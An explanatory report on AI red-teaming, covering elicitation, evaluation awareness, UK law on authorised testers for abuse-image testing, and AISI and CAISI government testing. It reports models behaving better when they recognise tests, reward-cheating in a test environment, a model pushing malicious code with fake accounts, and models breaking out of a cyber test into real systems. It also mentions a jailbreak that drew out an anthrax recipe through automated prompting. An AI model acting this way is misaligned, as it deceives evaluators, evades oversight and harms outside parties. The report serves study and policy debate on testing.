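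The error can be very large. Suppose a model has 100 gaps. Any competent biologist might spot 40 of them, but the other 60 require a speciality that neither team has. If each team finds 20 of the easier 40, they will have about ten findings in common. The formula then gives an estimate of 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40 gaps, which leaves out the 60 that neither team could find.

A small overlap does not prove that two teams have different blind spots either. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) had AI models search software for vulnerabilities twice and compared the confirmed findings. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of all findings appeared in both runs, compared with 32% for the two teams in the example. So two runs of the same attacker can, by chance, overlap almost as little as two separate teams, even though both runs share every weakness.

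Some versions of the statistical method allow for some of this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them into four types, according to whether flaws differ in how easy they are to find and whether testers differ in skill. These versions can reduce the bias, but no formula can account for a kind of flaw that nobody on any team knows how to look for.

The estimate also depends on someone's judgement about whether two findings are the same gap. Two jailbreaks that both rely on role-play could count as one weakness or two, and counting them separately reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. The estimate is most useful as a warning, because if two good teams have hardly any findings in common, there are probably many more gaps to find.

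### Weak elicitation and changed models

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. If it is weak, a dangerous model can look harmless. *Incalmo* (2025) showed how large this effect can be by testing Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 simulated computer networks with two different support programs. The model broke into 37 networks with the better program and three with the other, which had been the best earlier system. A tester who had only the older program could honestly have reported that the model was poor at attacking networks.

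Elicitation also limits how long a clean result stays valid. Six months after release, someone may write a better support program that lets the unchanged model do things it could not do in the test. Developers recognise the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has separate sections on elicitation for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation.

Developers often change a model between testing and release. Anthropic had almost seven weeks to do so between METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 and the launch. Any change can close some gaps and open others. Some changes are repairs the red team asked for, so more successful testing makes the released model differ more from the one the team attacked.

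AISI ran Mythos 5 without its safeguards, as is usual in cyber tests, so the nine bad runs out of 43 do not give a failure rate for a protected model such as Fable 5. A clean result from a test with safeguards on, however, no longer applies if someone steals the model or gets around the filters.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test, which can change how it behaves. It is now very common in the strongest models. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. This figure comes from *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In June, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation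 awareness to near the American level within a few months.

The 96% measures how often the model raised the question, not how often this affected what it did. Anthropic has a measure closer to the second, in which investigators use tools that read a model's internal states and a judge then scores whether awareness of a test affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met that standard, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little information about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

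Other researchers have tried to measure the effect, with mixed results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, which made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results a great deal, and giving it a false purpose changed them in the opposite direction.

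peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in the more worrying direction. In a test environment that tempts models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It fits Hsu and Arnesen's result fairly well, though, because the added line also hints at what the test is measuring.

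Experts with full access to the transcripts can still disagree about why a model behaved well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when investigators followed up the July incident. AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement. An improvement that came from training should carry over to real use, but one that depended on recognising the test may not.

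Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that wrongly concludes it is in a test can do real damage.

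Testers mostly detect evaluation awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, and this method is becoming less reliable. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. A model with this ability could also recognise a test without showing any sign of it in its written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

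### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and Sinha charged that AI red-teaming is security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They based the charge on 104 research papers and six exercises, including the DEF CON event and tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Every exercise revealed problematic behaviour, but no developer withheld its model as a result. Developers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only half the cases, and they often described their fixes in too little detail for outsiders to judge whether the fixes had worked.

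The testing was uneven. Crowd workers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stick with whatever harm was easiest to produce, so more complex dangers may have gone untested. Feffer and Sinha also doubted that anyone involved could stop a release, because employees have a conflict of interest and outsiders usually lack the power. They warned that without better reporting, red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process".

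The absence of a blocked release does not prove that testing was ineffective, because a developer that finds a fault can repair it and then launch, as testing is meant to allow. Six exercises drawn from public reports also cannot show how often companies privately delayed or dropped a model, and Feffer and Sinha acknowledge that they could see only what companies disclosed.

Their own results are the best reply to the charge. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which pure theatre would not have done. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red-teaming and answer it with cases from Microsoft, such as an outdated component in a video-processing application. Although they are describing their own team's work, the flaw was real.

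Majumdar and colleagues agree with part of the criticism. They regard red-teaming as a small part of a larger set of tools, and think current practice focuses too narrowly on technical flaws. Industry support is a less convincing defence of red-teaming, because a practice can be popular without being effective. Feffer and Sinha cite a survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that leading AI laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

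The charge is strongest against a developer that reports finding no problems and gives no details. Feffer and Sinha want every report to state the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developer did in response, and what other evaluations the model had. A reader would also need the number of independent attempts to apply the 3/n rule, and the number of findings two teams had in common to estimate how many both missed.

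## Legal permission to test and Britain's authorised testers

A team can count successful and failed attacks only if the law allows it to make them. In Britain, testing a model directly for its ability to produce child sexual abuse material risks breaking the law, because the ban on creating or possessing such material covers images made entirely by AI.

Developers have had to work around this. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes most companies as relying on "indirect and imperfect methods". For example, a company might check whether its model will draw nudity and whether it will draw children, then guess whether it would combine the two. Charities have the same problem. The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds such material online and has it taken down, warned that testers risked breaking the law even if they created a criminal image by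 accident (IWF, 2025).

The foundation's figures show why the government wanted to act. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) cites 426 reports of AI-generated material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. Each report is a web page, which may hold many images. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. These figures cover only what one charity found, and they do not show which models are easiest to misuse, something direct tests could reveal.

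### What the Act allows

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, provides for a "technology testing defence". Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations giving authorised testers a defence to certain offences. An authorised tester is a person or body that a government has legally permitted to carry out tests that would otherwise be unlawful.

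Testing under the Act can have either of two purposes. The first is to investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material. This would cover a model that police found on an offender's computer. The second is to find out whether a technology can create such material at all, which would cover an ordinary image generator before its launch. The defence can also extend to activities "in connection with" a test, presumably including storing an illegal output long enough to record it.

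Section 112 lists the offences, which include indecent images of children, extreme pornography, and intimate images shared or created without consent, with separate lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland. They also include possession of a "paedophile manual", so the defence is relevant to chatbots as well as image generators. The power in the original Bill was limited to image generators. Hanson's letter to the opposition, *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, explained that the new clauses would also allow tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming.

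The list in section 112 omits three offences created by the same Act. One is making or supplying a tool for generating fake intimate images, often called a nudification tool. A developer that removed an image model's safeguards and passed it to an outside team might worry about committing this offence. The developer would have a defence if it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using the tool without the consent of the person pictured, but a defence is less reassuring than an authorisation. The other two are pornography offences. Ministers can add any of the three by regulations.

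Parliament votes on some of these decisions and leaves the rest to ministers:

| Decision | Who makes it | Parliament's part |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the defence, and any offence of breaking a tester's conditions | Secretary of State, by regulations | Both Houses must approve a draft |
| Changing the list of offences | Secretary of State, by regulations | Both Houses must approve a draft |
| Authorising a particular tester | Secretary of State | None |
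| Setting conditions for a particular tester | Secretary of State | None, unless the regulations themselves contain the conditions |
| Changing, suspending or withdrawing an authorisation | Secretary of State, as the regulations provide | None on the individual case |

The regulations may also require testers to pay fees to recover the government's costs. If the regulations make it an offence to break a condition, the maximum penalty is a fine. But depending on how ministers draft them, a tester who broke a condition might lose the defence and be prosecuted for the underlying offence, which can carry a prison sentence.

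The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) argues that individual authorisations should not go through Parliament. The Home Office regards choosing a tester and setting its conditions as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". It also expects the list of testers to change, and wants to approve new ones quickly so that testing does not lapse. This is reasonable, since a parliamentary vote on each charity or company would be slow and most members could not judge the testers' competence. But the Act does not require ministers to publish the names of authorised testers, explain why they chose them or apply any particular standard of skill. Parliament could insist on all three when it votes on the regulations.

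### Not yet in use

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, allowing ministers to make regulations. Testers have no defence under the scheme until ministers do so. The government does not appear to have made any regulations or authorised anyone by early December 2026, more than a year after ministers announced the scheme. A developer that tried to generate an abuse image as a test would probably still be taking the same legal risk as before.

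Ministers must still consult the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on anything within their powers, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the draft. AISI has promised to work with the Home Office to consult industry, child-safety organisations, police and academics about the conditions. The conditions are meant to prevent illegal images from leaking, limit the tests and protect the wellbeing of the people who have to look at the results.

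Ministers have named the Internet Watch Foundation and AI developers as likely testers, and AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number" of organisations. The Home Secretary could also authorise civil servants. Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the intelligence agencies have their own defences to the new offence of making or possessing an abuse-image generator. The offence still had no start date in August 2026.

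The foundation's analysts know which images are illegal and how offenders behave, but have less reason to know how to defeat a model's safeguards. A developer's red team is likely to know more about safeguards and less about illegal images and offenders. The Act gives an authorised tester no right of access, so the foundation would also need a developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Otherwise it could test only products that were already public.

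The defence also applies only in the United Kingdom. Most of the leading developers are American, and American federal law separately criminalises child sexual abuse material. A British authorisation would not protect a red-teamer in San Francisco, so a company might have to move this part of its testing to Britain or give the work to a British organisation.

Testing before release has limits too. The Home Office factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes offenders who take off-the-shelf models and train them further on abuse imagery. AISI accepts that checks on a base model cannot fully prevent this, particularly when people can download the model and run it on their own computers. A tester could try to measure how much extra training it takes to turn a harmless model into a dangerous one. That would mean building an illegal image generator. Section 112 covers this offence,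 so the regulations could permit the experiment, though ministers might not want to license it.

AISI has also published a voluntary safety protocol with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, on what developers and hosting platforms should do about the risks that tests reveal. According to the protocol, reliably detecting abuse images in training data and model outputs is an unsolved technical problem.

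### Permission without a duty

The main objection to the scheme is that nobody has to use it. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, welcomed the defence because a company or regulator should not commit a crime by red-teaming. But she called it "permission, not obligation" in the debate of 2 March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026). Rani Govender, a spokeswoman for the children's charity NSPCC, also supported the reform but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

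Kidron gave the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had produced sexual images of real people, including children, a few weeks earlier. She cited an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate that users had made at least 23,000 images featuring children with Grok's nudification tool. An offence aimed at specialised image generators would not have covered Grok, because it was a mainstream product that wasn't built for this purpose.

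Her Amendment 209 would have required online services, including large language models, to assess the risk that people would use them to create abuse images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it to Ofcom or the National Crime Agency, and 14 days to agree on steps to reduce it. For companies outside the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on internet harms, the penalty could have reached £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Lord Pannick, a barrister, added that a legal duty would help parents who sued a provider for damages.

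The amendment would not have required red-teaming. Baroness Benjamin argued in the debate that risk assessments should include it, but the text did not mention it, and a provider could have done its assessment on paper. Lord Davies, speaking for the Conservatives, asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and what would happen if one was superficial. Kidron replied that Parliament normally passes the duty first and leaves the regulator to write the guidance. This is common, but whether the duty produced any real tests would have depended on the details of that guidance.

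Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, opposed the amendment mainly because he thought it would duplicate the Online Safety Act and could create legal uncertainty, and because he wanted the police to spend their resources on protecting children and arresting offenders. He preferred a new power to bring chatbots and other unregulated AI services under the Online Safety Act, which already requires providers of regulated services to assess the risk of illegal content. The testing defence would then help companies carry out those assessments. Kidron replied that officials had told her the government's policy covered only chatbots, and that nobody could confirm it would extend to all generative models.

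The Lords rejected Amendment 209 by 145 votes to 121. On 18 March they accepted the government's alternative by 83 to 64 (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill* voting record, 2026). Kidron complained that the alternative was a very broad power without matching substance, since ministers could decide whether and when to use it (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Peers also voted, against the government's wishes, for new offences of creating or providing a chatbot that can make illegal content (House of Commons Library, 2026). On 16 April Kidron asked the Lords to insist on six of its amendments and lost by 121 votes to 115.

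The government's worry about duplication is weaker because the duties that might be duplicated don't yet apply to every image model and, like the testing defence, depend on further regulations. Kidron's argument also has a practical basis, because a voluntary scheme will mostly attract developers that already care about the problem. Still, it made sense to deal with permission first. Until testers have a defence, a duty to test thoroughly would push companies towards committing an offence, and a duty to assess the risk without generating images would leave them with the imperfect methods they use now.

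### Other legal obstacles

Trying to make a model generate child sexual abuse material is the clearest case of a test that is itself a crime, but several other laws also restrict outside teams. The most general are computer misuse laws such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prohibit unauthorised access to computers. A team working for the developer has permission to test at least the developer's own systems, but it is less certain whether an independent researcher with an ordinary account does.

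In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. Typing a jailbreak into a chatbot is therefore probably not a federal computer crime, though using one to read another customer's files might be. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it covers research into security flaws, which may not include getting a model to produce racist text or instructions for a weapon.

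Britain has had no equivalent defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Portugal adopted such a defence that month, on conditions that include reporting the flaw promptly.

A developer's permission also does not cover other people's computers. Anthropic reported this year that Claude models had broken out of a misconfigured cyber test and into real systems, whose owners had not consented. A safe harbour that protects a tester from the developer would not protect the tester from claims by those owners.

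Terms of service create a more everyday problem. Developers commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which is what red teams do, and can close an account without going to court. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that fear of suspension or legal action discourages independent researchers. They proposed that developers offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue over good-faith research, and a technical one, which is a promise not to suspend the accounts of people doing it. The technical safe harbour is harder to run because developers can't easily tell a good-faith jailbreak from a malicious one. Longpre and Kapoor suggested that independent bodies could vet researchers, so that developers would not choose who evaluates their models.

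American copyright law also prohibits bypassing digital locks on protected works, including software. Security researchers have an exemption, and in 2024 campaigners asked the US Copyright Office for a similar one covering research into bias and other harmful outputs of AI models. The Office accepted that the research mattered but refused because it thought the obstacles came mostly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. The Office reviews exemptions every three years, so the next set is due in October 2027.

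Nuclear weapons raise a different difficulty because the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about their design secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out from public sources. An outside team without security clearance could not check whether a model's answer was correct, and might break the law by sharing it. In practice, this leaves the most sensitive tests to government specialists, such as those at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which has worked with Anthropic on testing Claude.

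Some organisations have adopted safe harbours of their own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as leaving users' confidential data alone and following the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. This commitment is part of the code's provisions on monitoring after release, so it protects testers less before release. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Participating companies agree to treat good-faith testing of their systems as authorised.

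## Government testers working by agreement with developers

Some tests need people with security clearances or secret knowledge of weapons, whom only a government can employ. Britain and the United States both have such testers. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, examine frontier models before release, but neither can order a developer to provide one.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

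Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him how fast AI was advancing. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government backing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many left jobs paying millions of dollars at AI companies.

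The newspaper's reporter watched four AISI experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked for the ingredients in various ways, so a team that stopped there could have reported that the safeguards worked. The experts then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe.

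The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods it developed in its first year. It planned to start with quick automated tests and move on to slower ones if the results were worrying or surprising:

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
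| 2. Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| 3. Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of human users | Several weeks |

In this design, a weak first-tier test could miss a danger, so that nobody orders the more thorough tests. AISI recognised this risk and said it was an open question how far the quick tests could substitute for the slow ones.

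AISI's expert red-teaming took two forms. In scenario-based probing, specialists checked whether a model would help with the known steps of a particular activity, such as a crime. In goal-based probing, they gave it a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and explored how far it could get. They usually tested each scenario only once. By the calculation behind the 3/n rule, one attempt without a failure is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95%, so these sessions are much better at revealing what a model can do than at showing that a safeguard holds.

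The studies of human users compare how well people do a task with a model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. This avoids a weakness in Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5.2, where participants had to guess how they would have done without the model. But these studies take a long time, and AISI did not think it practical to run one for every danger.

AISI also wrote that the science was too new for its tests to certify a model as safe. Its attacks have since become more sophisticated, but the warning still applies because evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, has made it harder to trust a test that finds no problems.

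### What AISI found in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, fearing that people would use it to find and exploit flaws in computer networks. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Six days is too short for the full expert red-teaming in AISI's third tier, so AISI probably started before the announcement or ran a lighter set of tests.

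One of AISI's cyber tests that spring was a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The New York Times reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. Long attacks are hard because errors accumulate. A model that got each step right 95% of the time and could not retry would finish all 32 steps in about one attempt in five. A model that completes the whole attack must be very reliable at each step or good at recovering from its mistakes.

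Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview when AISI published its findings, so their publication cannot have prompted the restriction. Security experts cited the findings widely because they gave people without access to the model some independent evidence about it.

AISI's tests of safeguards have a more direct effect on developers. Its red team recently took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the newspaper that AISI shares such results with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," he said. Outsiders rarely learn which filter or training method the company changed, or whether AISI could still break the repaired version. Feffer and Sinha made the same complaint about the exercises they reviewed.

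AISI also has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell its researchers how they trained and built their top models. It keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies. Secrecy is sensible for findings such as a working method of making a chatbot explain anthrax, but the public cannot check some of AISI's work as a result.

### CAISI's agreements and its 40 evaluations

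The US government set up its testing centre in 2024 under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. The department gave it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

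Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The xAI agreement is a point in favour of the voluntary approach, because xAI had a poor record of keeping its own safety commitments.

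The agreements cover testing before and after release, along with other research. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from across government can take part, and testers can work in classified facilities, which most private teams could not offer. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

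Forty evaluations is a lot for a small agency, but the figure is hard to interpret because it does not separate tests before release from tests afterwards. An evaluation could also be anything from a few days of automated questions to weeks of expert work. The first two agreements did not provide for making the tests public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So outsiders can't work out how many of the 40 led a developer to change something.

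CAISI has done all this with little money. According to a think tank cited in Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026), it had received $30 million in total since 2024, less than similar centres in Canada and Singapore. The think tank wanted Congress to provide $50–100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, had earlier proposed up to $155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up facilities such as high-security computing.

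### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a second, more secretive route for testing, led by national security agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

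Agencies use the benchmark, which measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects secret government systems, decides which models qualify. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role in designing the scheme.

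The order's definition would not cover a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking. CAISI's agreements still allow tests for biological risks, so the two routes can complement each other. But a company might assume that a model below the NSA's threshold had been found safe overall, even though the benchmark had measured only its cyber abilities.

Keeping the questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass, and an attacker could learn which techniques worry the government most. However, the order also keeps the threshold secret, except from developers and researchers with whom officials choose to share the assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outside expert can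 catch errors.

The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. But because they depend on the government, they would be better at catching an NSA technical error than at resisting political pressure.

A participating developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Under the order, this period ends when those partners get access, which may be earlier than the public release date that news reports often use. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

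Thirty days would be enough for AISI's most thorough tier of testing, and is longer than the ten business days METR had with Mythos 5.1. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply.

### The trusted partners

The trusted partners' main job is to defend computer systems, not to red-team the model. Under the order, their early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, might use a new model to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals had the same tool. The order also calls for officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. It sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

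Developers and the government choose the partners together, but the order contains no selection criteria. The choice matters commercially because a bank with a month's head start on its software flaws is safer than a competitor without one. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. An excluded company could then see why it had failed to qualify, which it can't do now.

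Early access also creates a security risk, because every additional partner is another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would be an attractive target too.

### What "voluntary" means in the order

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government cannot veto a launch and that developers who take part keep control of the timing. The firm also says the voluntary provisions may later be included in government contracts and security standards, which would make them harder to avoid.

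The clause prevents officials from using that section to create a licence, but it does not remove powers they have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and to stop foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access to the models, as Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports.

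The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer that thinks the NSA has misclassified its model can't use the order to sue, and neither can a member of the public who thinks the agency has overlooked a dangerous one.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Many people expected the framework to be published because the order classifies only the benchmark. A White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to share a document with the whole world just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

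Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with some smaller firms. Outsiders know about the framework's contents mainly from unnamed people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

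According to those sources, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. It was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. This matters to Britain because AISI's access to American models depends on good relations with both the companies and the US government.

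Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This avoids the drawback of METR's work on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, but leaves less time to fix problems. Testing both an early snapshot and the final version would address both issues, but would give the government's few testers more work.

The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This gap is odd because testing before release is especially valuable for a model that its developer cannot recall. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for leading Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. Once an open model is released, government testers can examine it without the developer's consent, but criminals can download it too. CAISI and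 AISI did evaluate Kimi K3, and a letter by Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quotes their preliminary finding that its guardrails do "not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development".

Secrecy also affects competition, because a small company can't plan for rules it hasn't read, while the three largest laboratories helped to revise them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework. The White House had still not released it by 10 September (CBS News, 2026), and does not appear to have done so by early December.

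### Whether a state tester is independent

A government tester does not need fees from developers, which gives it an advantage over a private contractor. AISI has also taken some care over personal financial interests. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. But a financially independent tester can still answer to politicians who want a particular result.

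The recent turnover of directors at CAISI is a concern. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after a few months. Khanna cites public reports that the White House ousted both men, while the Associated Press reported that Fall resigned. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of them. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about the reported instruction. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presents publication as a way to keep America competitive. In August Khanna, a Democrat, asked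 the Commerce Department to justify the blocking of reports, the directors' departures and the removal of documents about CAISI's agreements with companies.

The centre still publishes some information. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comments on draft testing guidance on 24 November. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI.) Guidance on methods helps other testers but does not disclose what CAISSI found in a particular model.

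Control has also moved towards the White House. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had, about six months earlier, invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

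The Associated Press then reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former government officials who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said in a statement that Trump had formally set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

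The evidence for the informal arrangement is fairly good. The sources are anonymous, but their account fits the earlier report, in which a White House official defended a similar change. There is no public evidence that anyone altered a test result, but critics worry that it could happen, and that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. As long as CAISI does not publish its evaluations, outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

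Supporters of the change argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It could use the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's. A warning is also more useful if it quickly reaches someone who can act on it, and CAISI has no power to delay a launch. But the centre could send urgent warnings to the White House without the White House managing its staff.

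Political influence could also work against a developer. Gizmodo notes that the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Some people would suspect a grudge if the same administration later reported a serious flaw in Claude, or favouritism if it reported no flaws in a friendlier company's model. Publishing its methods and results would help an honest tester answer both suspicions.

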